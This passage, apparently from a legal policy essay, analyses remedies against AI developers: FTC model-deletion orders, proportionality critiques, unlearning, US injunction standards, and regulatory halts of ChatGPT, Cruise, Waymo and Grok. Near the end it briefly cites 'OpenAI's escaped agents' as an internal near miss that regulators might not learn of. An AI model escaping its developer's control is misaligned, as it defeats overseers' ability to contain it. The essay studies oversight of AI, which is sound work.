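| Ring, 2023 | Mishandled customers' video recordings | Models built by reviewing the videos, unless deletion was "technically infeasible" |
| Edmodo, 2023 | Broke the children's privacy law with an educational service | Models built with the children's data |
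| Amazon, 2023 | Kept children's Alexa voice recordings and used them to train speech recognition | Nothing it had already built |
| Rite Aid, 2024 | Used face recognition that wrongly identified customers as criminals | Models derived from the customers' photos and videos |
| Avast, 2024 | Sold browsing data after promising to block tracking | Models and software based on the browsing data |

Amazon's order only barred it from using the recordings to build or improve models once it should have deleted those recordings. Ring, which Amazon owns, had to delete models, an odd difference given that the two orders came about a month apart. Ring's order made an exception for infeasible deletion, which left room for argument about what the company could separate from the rest of its software.

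Everalbum, which also sold face recognition to businesses under the name Paravision, is the clearest example of how a deletion order affects an operating company. In 2019 its technology led a US government ranking of 88 suppliers, according to Biometric Update's *Ever AI rebrands as Paravision and tops NIST facial biometrics 1:1 leaderboard*. The company closed its photo app in 2020, saying in Paravision's *Why we are closing the Ever photo storage service* that the app could not compete. When the FTC announced the settlement in January 2021, Paravision replied that it had already made the change and that its newest model used none of the app's data, according to Biometric Update's *FTC declares facial recognition surveillance tech dangerous*. In its later compliance report to the FTC, Paravision still described its technology as among the highest ranked in the world.

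The FTC's order made Everalbum delete models that it had already replaced. The investigation or bad publicity may have prompted the replacement, which would count as an effect of enforcement. The threat of deletion probably mattered less, since the FTC had previously used the remedy only against Cambridge Analytica and its associates. The case also suggests that statutes with fixed damages are a strong deterrent. According to the FTC, Everalbum switched on face recognition automatically for all mobile users except those in three US states and the European Union, which presumably had stricter privacy laws.

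### Three million dating photos

In 2014 Matthew Zeiler, the founder of the face-recognition company Clarifai, wanted pictures to train on. He wrote to a co-founder of the dating site OkCupid that it "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this," according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. The site gave Clarifai nearly three million user photos, along with location and demographic data, and set no limits on their use. Its privacy policy allowed it to share data only with certain business partners, which did not include Clarifai, or after users had a chance to refuse.

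The FTC alleges that, starting in September 2014, OkCupid and its owner, Match, took steps to hide the transfer. When The New York Times reported in 2019 that Clarifai had obtained the photos, OkCupid told reporters and users that it was not involved with Clarifai. The FTC then opened an inquiry and had to go to court to make OkCupid turn over information.

OkCupid and Match settled with the FTC on March 30, 2026. They admitted no wrongdoing and agreed not to misrepresent how they handle personal data. PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) explains that they paid no fine because the FTC can't impose one for this kind of first offense. Lawyers at Venable noted that, unlike many earlier privacy orders, this one did not require a compliance program.

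Clarifai certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted the photos. On April 16 it told the office of Democratic Representative Lori Trahan that it had also deleted the models trained on them. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of anything, and the agency's summary of the settlement lists no duty to delete. Officials seem to have asked for the deletion anyway, since Clarifai certified it to them. Trahan called it a step in the right direction but said the FTC "should have never settled for less in the first place."

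The threat of deletion can't have influenced the 2014 transfer, because the FTC had not yet used the remedy. But a developer considering using improperly obtained data today can learn from the case how long it might keep the resulting model. Suppose a model's yearly profit halves every two years as better models appear. After twelve years, the developer has collected 98% of the profit the model would ever earn. If the developer also discounts future money at 8% a year, certain deletion after twelve years lowers the model's initial value by about 0.6%.

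Early profits can also fund later success. Clarifai went on to win US military contracts and investment from the chipmaker Nvidia. It never disclosed how long it used the models, so outsiders cannot tell how much the photos helped. Deleting the models could not have undone any benefit the company had already gained from them.

The longer a violation stays hidden, the less a company loses by deleting the model, so the remedy gives companies a reason to hide violations. A fine equal to the company's gain plus interest would keep its value over the same period, but the FTC couldn't have imposed one on OkCupid.

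### The deterrence claim

Supporters expect deletion orders to deter companies when fines do not. Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner when the first orders came out, wrote with two colleagues that the remedy should show companies that training AI on illegally collected data is "not worth it." Chopra wrote that Everalbum had to forfeit "the fruits of its deception." The law professor Tiffany Li argues that the risk of losing a model would make companies more careful with data, and she would give individuals a legal right to demand deletion. Jevan Hutson and Ben Winters think the remedy would discourage reckless data collection and reward companies that keep track of what is in their datasets.

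Wilf-Townsend collects these arguments and agrees with much of the reasoning. Companies usually want data in order to use it, so an order to delete only the data lets them keep most of the benefit. If the model is deleted, an agency also doesn't have to estimate the company's gain, which is hard when the wrong is part of a lucrative business. Deleting the model also stops harm that would continue after the data is gone. A model can reveal its training data, as when Google researchers extracted more than 10,000 verbatim passages from ChatGPT, and it can infer private information about people who were never in that data.

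Deletion orders have another advantage under US law. *AMG Capital v. FTC* bars the FTC from using its injunction power to obtain money, but Wilf-Townsend thinks the decision still allows deletion orders, because they concern future conduct. If so, the FTC can threaten a first-time offender with the loss of a valuable model even though it cannot threaten a fine. Private plaintiffs who can't prove a past loss, like most of the class in *TransUnion*, may also have standing to seek an order against a continuing risk.

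It is unclear whether these orders have changed companies' behavior. Nobody seems to have compared how companies handled data before and after 2019, and the orders themselves are weak evidence of deterrence. Cambridge Analytica was defunct, Everalbum had moved on from its photo app, and Edmodo could not pay its fine. Rite Aid sold medicines and groceries, so losing some face-recognition models did little harm to its business. Google, Facebook and Amazon had far more valuable software at stake, and the FTC let them keep it. As Chopra pointed out, Facebook did not have to give up any face-recognition technology in 2019, even though the FTC said it had violated an earlier order.

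Other companies seem to have heard about the remedy. Lee cites a law firm's advice calling it "potent," and lawyers warn clients about threats they consider real. Thornton and colleagues found that news of penalties mostly led companies to review their procedures, and fear of deletion may have led them to review their data records too. But the OkCupid case is the FTC's first over deceptive or unfair privacy practices under its current chair, and the settlement did not require deletion even though the photos had been used to train face-recognition models. Clarifai owned those models and was not a defendant, so the FTC had weaker grounds for an order than it had against Everalbum. Still, a company that read the settlement would have reason to lower its estimate of the risk.

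### One bad page in a library

Wilf-Townsend's main criticism is of the phrase "in whole or in part." He calls it a "no bad bytes" rule because any amount of unlawful data requires deleting the entire model, no matter how little the data contributed or how innocently the developer acquired it. Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.2 million tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, while OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion. If using Shakespeare had been illegal, the rule would have required OpenAI to destroy GPT-4 over 0.000009% of its training data. A single improperly used 500-word blog post would have the same effect.

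Ordinary profit disgorgement, by contrast, takes only the profit that came from the wrong, which the claimant has to reasonably estimate. Suppose that improper data adds $5 million to the value of a $50 billion model, and that the authorities catch one such violation in ten. Dividing the gain by the probability of detection gives a penalty of $50 million, while deleting the model would cost a thousand times as much.

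Some supporters see the severity of these orders as an advantage, since large fines have had little effect on large companies. Wilf-Townsend replies that even a multiplied penalty has to bear some relation to the harm. Otherwise, he argues, nobody would invest in large models, including useful ones, because no developer can check the origin of every page of training data. He also worries that a person with a trivial claim could sue, threaten a company's main asset and demand a large settlement.

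Wilf-Townsend concedes that the FTC's deletion orders so far were plausibly proportionate, because they concerned specialized models that depended heavily on the improper data. He is concerned instead about private plaintiffs, who have no duty to show restraint. Although one author's essays may add almost nothing to a model, the writings of ten million people may add a great deal. He accepts that when many people are harmed, their combined interests could outweigh the developer's, and suggests class actions as the way to bring those interests before a court.

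He proposes instead that a judge first estimate roughly how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is appropriate. If not, the judge should ask whether the developer knew it was breaking the law, whether the model will keep harming the plaintiff, who else relies on it, and whether a milder order would do. He compares the problem to a building that extends onto a neighbor's land. Courts usually let the building stand and make its owner pay the neighbor if the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive, and the builder made an honest mistake.

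The question about knowledge is the most useful part of the test for deterrence. A developer can avoid the threat of deletion by not downloading a pirated library, but one that buys a mislabeled dataset in good faith can do little to avoid it. Threatening deletion only when developers knowingly use pirated data would therefore deter them without discouraging careful developers.

### Destroy the model or publish it

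Some critics object to destroying useful models. Straub, a computer scientist, points out in *Algorithmic Disgorgement is Bad for Science and Society* (2023) that the SEC doesn't destroy the illegal profits it recovers. He would make the company remove personal data from the model and release it to researchers, public agencies and nonprofits. The company could keep using the model, but so could its competitors. He thinks this might deter even better than deletion, because a company can rebuild a deleted model if its employees remember how they made it, but it can't take back an advantage it has had to share.

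The main objection to publishing a model is that it can contain personal data. Researchers have extracted thousands of passages of training data from ChatGPT, so publishing a model trained on children's health records or dating photos could expose the same people a second time. Straub would withhold sensitive data or restrict its use, and he accepts deletion for models with no public value. But the company would have to prove that the model leaks nothing, which is harder than deleting it. Publication would also greatly increase the risk from a model that is dangerous in itself, such as one that could help an attacker shut down a power grid.

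Straub's essay identifies no scientific advance that the FTC's orders have destroyed, and the models in those cases were mostly used commercially, for example to target advertisements and recognize customers. The objection would be stronger for a general-purpose model that hospitals and laboratories rely on. His argument about enforcement is more convincing. An American agency can't easily reach copies abroad, and he asks how the FTC could be sure that a company had deleted everything. The Cambridge Analytica order relied on a sworn statement. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in a file, and anyone who keeps a copy keeps most of the model's abilities.

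### A threat that may be too large to believe

Deletion had the largest expected cost of any remedy in the invented power grid case, but that calculation assumed that a caught developer would certainly lose its model, which a small company might expect. Suppose a startup saves $1 million in license fees by training on photos that it has no right to use. If the FTC orders deletion, the startup has to buy the license and loses another $1 million in sales while it retrains. At 30% detection, its expected loss is $600,000, which is less than it saved. Deletion then has the same weakness as taking back the profit, because the cost of starting again isn't enough larger than the gain to make up for the low chance of being caught.

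Losing a frontier model would cost its developer enough to deter violations, but it is hard to imagine an order to delete one. Wilf-Townsend cites estimates that GPT-4 cost about $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra about $191 million, and those models are now years old. Lost sales would probably cost more than retraining. Suppose a developer saves $100 million by using unlicensed data in a model whose deletion would cost it $2 billion. If there is a 30% chance of detection and detection always leads to deletion, the expected cost is $600 million, and the developer would buy the licenses. If the developer thinks only one detected violation in fifty would lead to deletion, the expected cost falls to $12 million, and it would use the unlicensed data. The threat deters only if the developer thinks the chance of deletion after detection is at least one in six.

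Court actions so far don't suggest odds that high. Judges have signed several of the FTC's deletion orders, but only after the companies agreed to them. In 2025 Wilf-Townsend found no court ruling on whether the remedy was appropriate, and no court since then seems to have ordered a developer to destroy a model over its objection. Authors and publishers have asked courts for such orders. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 and requested the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its articles. By early 2024, plaintiffs in four of sixteen copyright suits against makers of generative AI had made a similar request.

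Under American copyright law, a court "may" order the destruction of equipment used to make unlawful copies, so a judge can refuse. The judge would normally apply the test for an injunction, which includes the hardship to each side and the public interest. Local News Matters describes a stricter standard, under which destruction must not prevent lawful activities and must be "the only remedy" that could prevent infringement. Almost any general-purpose model has lawful uses, so under that standard OpenAI would probably keep its models even if it lost the case.

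In September 2026 the publishers, OpenAI and Microsoft each asked the judge to decide central questions without a trial. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that, to measure the wrong, OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken. If each article had 1,000 words, they would make up roughly 0.1% of the text that reportedly trained GPT-4. News articles may be worth more to a model than their share of the text, but a judge who wanted a proportionate remedy would struggle to justify destroying a model trained almost entirely on other text.

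A request for deletion can still affect the outcome of a private suit. The defendant can pay the plaintiff to give up a deletion order, so even a small chance of one raises the price of a settlement. The FTC cannot make that deal, since an agency that sold permission to keep an unlawful model would be profiting from the violation. A frontier developer is therefore more likely to pay a larger settlement than to lose its model. Anthropic's settlement with authors fits this pattern, as the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files but not its models.

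German judges have come closest to ordering deletion. In July 2026 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against Suno, an AI music generator. According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*, Suno must stop storing six songs in the model's parameters and stop offering that model in Germany, or pay up to €250,000 for each violation. The court inferred that the model had memorized the songs because it could reproduce them from simple prompts containing the lyrics, though one song took 176 attempts. So far the ruling, which can still be appealed, is closer to a national ban than to deletion, because it doesn't require Suno to erase the model everywhere.

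The same court had ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics in November 2025, a decision now under appeal, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). That month the High Court in England found that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store copies of its training pictures. The disagreement matters for deletion because laws against possessing unlawful copies can apply to a trained model if it contains them. If the model contains no copies, a copyright owner can still challenge the copying done during training, but has a weaker case for destroying the model.

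### Removing the data's influence instead

A developer that could remove the influence of unlawful data from its model would not need to destroy the model. The reliable method is to retrain without that data, which for a large model costs about as much as deletion. Machine unlearning techniques are cheaper and adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain material. Related methods edit broader knowledge, such as knowledge of an artist's style. Developers can also train a model further to avoid certain outputs, or filter what users see.

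Shi and colleagues tested unlearning methods for language models in 2024. According to Wilf-Townsend, the methods generally failed to prevent privacy leaks as well as data owners would expect, and some damaged the model's other abilities. Filters and further training block the most common ways to get an output, but a determined user may find another. In the Suno case, two of the songs took 124 and 176 attempts to produce, so a technique that suppressed the songs for only the first hundred prompts would have failed on those two.

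If better unlearning techniques let a company remove the photos' influence for $50,000, an order to do so would protect the people in them but would be a weak deterrent. The startup's expected loss at 30% detection would fall from $600,000 to $15,000, while its chance of saving $1 million stayed the same. The startup would also keep the money the model earned before the order. Unlearning could replace deletion as a way to stop ongoing harm, but it would need to be paired with a fine to deter companies.

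Wilf-Townsend suggests a fee for each infringing output as another substitute for deletion. The developer would choose its own technical fix and pay less as the fix improved, and a court could set the fee above the plaintiff's loss as a deterrent. This requires a reliable count of infringing outputs and a rule for how similar a text or image must be to count as one. A copyright owner and a developer could probably agree on a similarity threshold, but a person whose private details appear in one answer out of millions may never learn of it.

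### Deleting a model for what it does

Lee argues that two different remedies share the same name. Deletion for bad data takes away what a company gained from collecting information unlawfully. Deletion for harmful use is closer to a product recall, because it removes a model that hurts people even if the company built it lawfully. She concludes that both are often a poor fit, because several companies usually supply the parts of an AI system and an order may target the wrong company.

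Rite Aid's case shows how an order can fail to cover the model that caused the harm. The drugstore chain bought its face-recognition system from a supplier, and the FTC accused it of using the system unfairly. The order covered the photos and videos that Rite Aid had collected and any model derived from them. Lee notes that the model that misidentified customers may not have been derived from that data, since the supplier had built it beforehand. Rite Aid also had to ask anyone who had received the data to delete what they had made from it, but it could not force them to. The supplier could presumably keep selling its original model to other shops.

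Deleting the supplier's model would also take it away from customers who used it carefully, and a general-purpose model could have millions of them. If the developer has published the weights, deletion may achieve little. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of Meta's Llama models, which exist in millions of copies that an order against Meta would not reach.

Nearly every deletion order so far depended on improper data, which leaves a large gap for harmful models built without it. Slaughter has suggested extending the remedy to biased decisions, price-setting and collusion, which might cover the rent software. But the FTC has not tested this extension in a contested case, and the software company could delete its model and build a similar one that raised rents just as much.

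The gap is even wider for rare disasters. In the power grid case, under the FTC's present approach, a developer that skipped the $200 million precaution but trained its model on licensed data would face no threat of deletion, while a developer that bought the precaution but trained on one stolen database would. The remedy gives both developers a reason to keep better records of their data but no reason to make their models safer.

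## Injunctions and suspensions of AI products

A court or regulator can stop a company from offering a model because it is dangerous, without requiring the company to delete it. The order can be limited to one country or one kind of road, and it can end as soon as the company fixes the problem. US courts require much more to issue such an order than some regulators require to suspend a permit, a difference that matters most for disasters that haven't happened yet.

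### What a US court requires

A plaintiff who asks a US federal court to stop something before trial normally has to show that they will probably win the case, that they will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favors them, and that an order would serve the public interest. Harm is irreparable if money can't make up for it later. Even a plaintiff who has won at trial has to show irreparable harm and satisfy the judge about the hardships and the public interest to get an injunction.

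A tenant who overpays $240 a year can recover the money after a trial, so a judge may not consider the loss irreparable, even though few tenants would sue for it. Deaths in a blackout are irreparable, but the plaintiff must also show that they are likely.

In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely. Environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's sonar training off southern California because it could injure whales. The lower courts had thought a possibility of irreparable harm was enough if the rest of the case was strong. The Navy pointed out that it had trained there for 40 years without a documented sonar injury to a marine mammal. An AI developer whose model has never caused a disaster could make the same argument. The Court added that the Navy's need to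 train would have outweighed the harm to whales anyway, and a developer with millions of users could argue something similar.

In the hypothetical power grid case, a firm that skips the precaution runs a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster. If the case takes two years to reach trial, the chance of a disaster before then is about 2%, too low to count as likely. The expected loss is about $2 billion, but a judge who first asks whether the harm is likely may never calculate it.

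A private plaintiff who wins an order before trial must also normally post security, which compensates the defendant if the order was wrong. Judges can set a token amount in public-interest cases, but a group trying to stop a model that earns $2 billion a year couldn't count on a judge doing so.

Federal agencies don't have to post security, and some face an easier test for an injunction. Under the FTC's statute, the court weighs the hardships and the agency's chance of winning, without requiring separate proof of irreparable harm. But in a 2024 labor case involving Starbucks, the Supreme Court held that an agency must pass the ordinary test unless Congress has clearly said otherwise. Lawmakers who want an AI regulator to be able to stop a release because a precaution is missing would need to write that into the law.

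### What a regulator can do without a court

A regulator that issues permits can suspend one immediately and let the company contest the decision afterwards. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the department can suspend a driverless-car permit immediately when it finds an unreasonable risk to public safety, and "there is no set time for a suspension." To get its permit back, the company has to satisfy the department that its cars are safe, whereas in court the plaintiff has to show that harm is likely. A company that wants the suspension lifted during an appeal generally has to pass a test much like the one in *Winter*.

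Regulators can suspend a company's permit only if the company needed one in the first place. Under the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a maker of driverless cars must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, then present a structured case that its vehicles are safe, before it can apply to carry the public. Developers of chatbots and other general-purpose models need no such permit in the United States, so regulators have no permit to suspend. European data protection authorities can get a similar result without a permit system, because the GDPR lets them temporarily ban a company from processing personal data.

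### Italy's block and Italy's fine

On March 30, 2023, ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in response. On April 12 the regulator offered to lift the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions by the end of the month. According to the Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), the conditions covered transparency, the rights of users and non-users, and the legal basis for training on their data. ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) reported that the service returned on April 28, two days before the deadline and 29 days after the order.

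OpenAI had made real changes by then. Lewis Silkin (2023), a law firm, describes a new page that told users and non-users what personal data OpenAI trains on. OpenAI also gave people across Europe a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. These changes took little effort, though. OpenAI didn't have to retrain anything, and it said it had no technical means of correcting false statements about people, so it offered to delete them instead.

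The fine came much later, in November 2024, when the Garante decided that OpenAI should pay €15 million. It announced the decision in December. According to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, the main grounds were that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not been open with users about it. The regulator also ordered a public awareness campaign. A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on March 18, 2026. PPC Land reported that the annulment covered both the fine and the campaign. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) described the Garante's decision as the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind on generative AI.

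ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI had set up its European headquarters in Ireland during the Italian investigation, and under the GDPR the regulator in a company's home country takes the lead. The 2023 block might also have been vulnerable if OpenAI had refused to comply and gone to court, but OpenAI wanted its service back and never challenged it. Italy would find it harder to block OpenAI's service today, because a regulator outside a company's home country can act alone only in urgent cases, and for no more than three months.

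Italy's block of ChatGPT probably worked because compliance was cheap and OpenAI worried that larger countries would follow, since Europe's regulators set up a joint task force on ChatGPT that April. Lost sales can't explain it. OpenAI complained that the €15 million fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, which puts that revenue below €1 million. Judged by direct cost alone, the fine would have worried the company far more than the block.

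OpenAI's experience may have influenced other companies. In June 2023 Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot, Bard, after the Irish regulator said it had not received enough information about privacy. Google released Bard there a month later with additional privacy controls. It may have been responding more to its own regulator than to OpenAI's experience, but this is one of the few cases in which the prospect of a halt delayed an AI release before anyone had complained about the product.

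### Cruise lost its permits and then its business

The contrast between a halt and a fine is sharper in the case of Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) mostly owned. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, but it failed to detect that she was underneath and dragged her more than 20 feet while trying to pull over.

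Cruise then gave regulators an incomplete account. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes a video call the next morning in which employees did not mention the dragging. They tried to play a video of it, but the crucial part failed to play. Cruise's written report that afternoon also left out the dragging. Cruise sent federal officials the full video the same day but did not correct its account in a second report ten days after the crash.

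California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 22 days after the crash, finding that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The DMV had already halved the permitted fleet in August, after a Cruise vehicle struck a firetruck (NACS, *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco*, 2023). The October order covered only California, but Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*) and recalled its whole fleet.

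Cruise's fines were small, totaling about $2.1 million. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, imposed its legal maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information. Cruise had first offered $75,000, and the commission asked why it shouldn't pay more. In September 2024, the company agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, for incomplete crash reports. That November, it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for the false report. SFist (2024) reports that the injured woman received an $8 million settlement.

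On December 10, 2024, 413 days after the suspension, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, which had never resumed driverless rides. GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year, according to General Motors' *GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles* (2024). The three fines together equaled less than one day of those savings.

The suspension was not the only reason Cruise failed. GM blamed the time and money it would take to grow, and an increasingly competitive market. It had cut Cruise's budget after the crash, and Cruise had lost many of its leaders. Mathews (2024) puts Cruise's cost to GM that year at $1.3 billion, with little revenue in return. A company with healthy profits elsewhere and a more patient owner might have waited for its permits. But many AI companies earn little today and depend on investors' belief in their future, which makes them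 especially vulnerable to a suspension with no end date.

The closure also left officials with little to supervise. NHTSA's order required two years of reports and quarterly meetings, and the criminal agreement required three years of compliance. GM announced the end of the robotaxi business less than a month after prosecutors announced the criminal agreement.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

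Waymo, Google's sister company, at first had an easier time with the same department in 2026. In May, it voluntarily stopped freeway rides after several of its cars drove into freeway sections closed for construction. It filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents and recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles through a software update (KFBK News Radio, *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026)). By July 29, its cars were returning to the freeways (Holt, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026)).

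The fix failed fourteen weeks later. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco, and a video of it spread widely. On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on any California freeway, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The cars had not hit anything or hurt anyone.

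Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the US, although California's order applied only within the state. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five affected markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. By November 21, Waymo had announced another recall (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). To return to California freeways, Waymo has to show the DMV that its system reliably handles construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no timetable (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

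Of the cases here, Waymo's comes closest to stopping a rare disaster in advance, because the DMV acted on near misses. Under *Winter*, a construction worker seeking an injunction would have had to show that an injury was likely, and Waymo could have answered that its cars had made many freeway trips without one. The case also shows the limits of a voluntary pause. Waymo stopped for two months, changed its software and decided for itself whether the change had worked, and then the cars repeated the behavior. California's order gives that decision to someone outside the company.

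Other companies may also have learned from these two cases that candor leads to lighter penalties. Cruise lost its driverless permits altogether after giving a misleading account, while Waymo reported its incidents and lost only its freeway access. But the difference could have nothing to do with honesty, since Cruise's car had injured someone and Waymo's had not, and the rules that expressly let the DMV impose targeted limits on location, speed or fleet size date only from April 2026.

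### Grok in Ireland, Southeast Asia and the United States

Regulators have tried halts, fines and lawsuits against Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. The first dispute began in August 2024, when Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the High Court for an urgent order to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train Grok. Within a week X agreed to stop using posts it had collected between May 7 and August 1. In September it made the promise permanent, and the commission ended the case without a fine. The quick result was an improvement on the commission's large fines, almost none of which it had collected by then. But X had already had three months to train on the posts, and the agreement didn't require it to delete any model.

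Around the start of 2026, users were asking Grok to turn ordinary photos of women and children into sexualized images, and it often did. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January. X first limited image generation to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia had both restored access by early February. Nobody can say how much the two blocks contributed to X's changes, because British and Californian officials had opened investigations in the same weeks and the images were causing outrage around the world.

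American states moved more slowly. Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23, 2026, more than ten months after the scandal, alleging that inadequate safeguards let users create the images (Outlook India's *'Weak Safeguards Were A Feature'* (2026)). Some victims have also sued, including plaintiffs who say Grok made naked images from photos taken of them as children (Hutchinson's *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (2026)). These suits could still end in injunctions, but any order would come long after the images spread.

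Minnesota banned "nudify" apps and websites from August 1, 2026, with fines of up to $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*. xAI sued days before the ban took effect, arguing that it violated the right to free speech. A judge refused to block the law (Moon, 2026, *Judge refuses xAI's request to stop a Minnesota law banning 'nudify' apps*), and xAI lost again in September, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026). In October, gen-ai.news' *Elon Musk’s xAI Blocks Minnesota’s Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps* (2026) reported that xAI had blocked the law before it could take effect. That conflicts with both earlier rulings, although an appeal could have changed the outcome since.

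### How much these cases prove

| Company | Halt | What happened next | Money penalty for related conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Italy | Data order, March 30, 2023 | New notices, objection form and age check; service back after 29 days | €15 million in 2024, annulled in 2026 |
| Cruise, California | Permits suspended, October 24, 2023 | Driverless service stopped nationwide; GM gave up after 413 days | $2.1 million in 2024 |
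| X, Ireland | Court application, August 2024 | Stopped using the disputed posts within days | None in that case |
| Waymo, California | Freeway restriction, November 11, 2026 | Freeway rides stopped in all five markets; new recall within ten days | None announced with the restriction |

In all four cases the companies changed something within days or weeks, while the fines in two of them came at least eight months after the halt. This difference partly reflects the kinds of problem that officials choose to handle with a halt. To lift its block, Italy mainly required notices and forms. Its fine concerned whether OpenAI could lawfully train on people's data at all, which OpenAI couldn't fix with a web page and had strong reason to contest. If the Garante had refused to lift the block until OpenAI retrained ChatGPT without Italians' data, OpenAI might have gone to court in 2023 or left Italy.

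Four well-known cases are also a poor sample, because halts that companies ignore get less attention. In January 2025, for example, the Garante issued a similar order against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, whose makers said that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. A halt does little to restrain a company that doesn't need the regulator's goodwill, much as fines did little to restrain Clearview.

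Publicity accompanied every halt. Waymo's cars were on video, and Cruise's cars were already unpopular with San Francisco's firefighters. No order required Waymo to stop freeway rides in Texas and Florida, which suggests that it was worried about more than the DMV. Johnson's work on press releases showed that publicity alone can change what employers do, so news coverage probably contributed to these quick responses.

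These cases are limited evidence of deterrence because they mostly show what companies did after their own products were halted. There is little evidence that a halt made other companies more careful in advance, and the best example is Google's delay of its chatbot. Waymo had seen Cruise's business collapse, yet it sent its cars back onto freeways with a fix that failed. Waymo may still have been more careful than it would otherwise have been, but there is no way to tell.

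All four halts also came after the conduct had begun. The DMV learned of Waymo's errors partly because anyone on the road could film them. Frontier developers' near misses, such as OpenAI's escaped agents, can happen inside a company's own computers, and regulators may not learn of them in time to order a halt.

### What a halt costs

Customers lose the product during a halt, and that loss can be large. Suppose the developer in the power grid case offers a model that gives other people $2 billion a year in benefits. A six-month halt costs them $1 billion. Without the precaution, the model would have caused an expected $500 million of harm over the same six months, so the halt does more damage than it prevents. Halts are worthwhile only if the threat of one makes developers take the precaution, or if a halt ends as soon as they take it. Regulators should therefore tie the length of a halt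 to the fix, as Italy and California did, rather than set a fixed term.

Italy's block on ChatGPT provides some direct evidence of lost benefits. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries before and after the block. Italian programmers' output fell by about half over the first two business days and then recovered, while Italians made more use of tools for getting around internet blocks. This suggests that a national block on a web service inconveniences people for a short time before they find ways around it. The same would probably happen with a dangerous model, and the people most determined to misuse it would be among the first to get around the block.

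Mistaken halts can cause deaths as well as inconvenience. Waymo says its cars are involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If that advantage holds on freeways, California's order makes passengers who switch to ordinary cars there less safe. But the figure covers all of Waymo's driverless miles, so it is weak evidence about the risk to a road crew behind a closure sign. The DMV limited the possible harm from its order by restricting only the roads in question. Restricting a general-purpose model to its safe uses is harder, because the same abilities can help both a hospital and an attacker.

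A regulator who halts a safe product also usually loses nothing, whereas a private plaintiff who obtains a wrongful injunction can lose the security it posted. The people who would have benefited from the product rarely know who they are. But regulators do come under pressure when they leave a dangerous product alone and someone dies. They therefore have a reason to halt too much after a scandal, when everybody is watching, and little reason to halt anything before one.

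When a company has to stop, its rivals gain, whether or not they are any safer. After Cruise lost its permits, Waymo became the only company allowed to run a commercial driverless service in California, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. The threat of a halt therefore helps deter even a company with little revenue, because it fears losing ground to rivals. But a government may refuse to halt its own country's leading developer because foreign rivals would gain.

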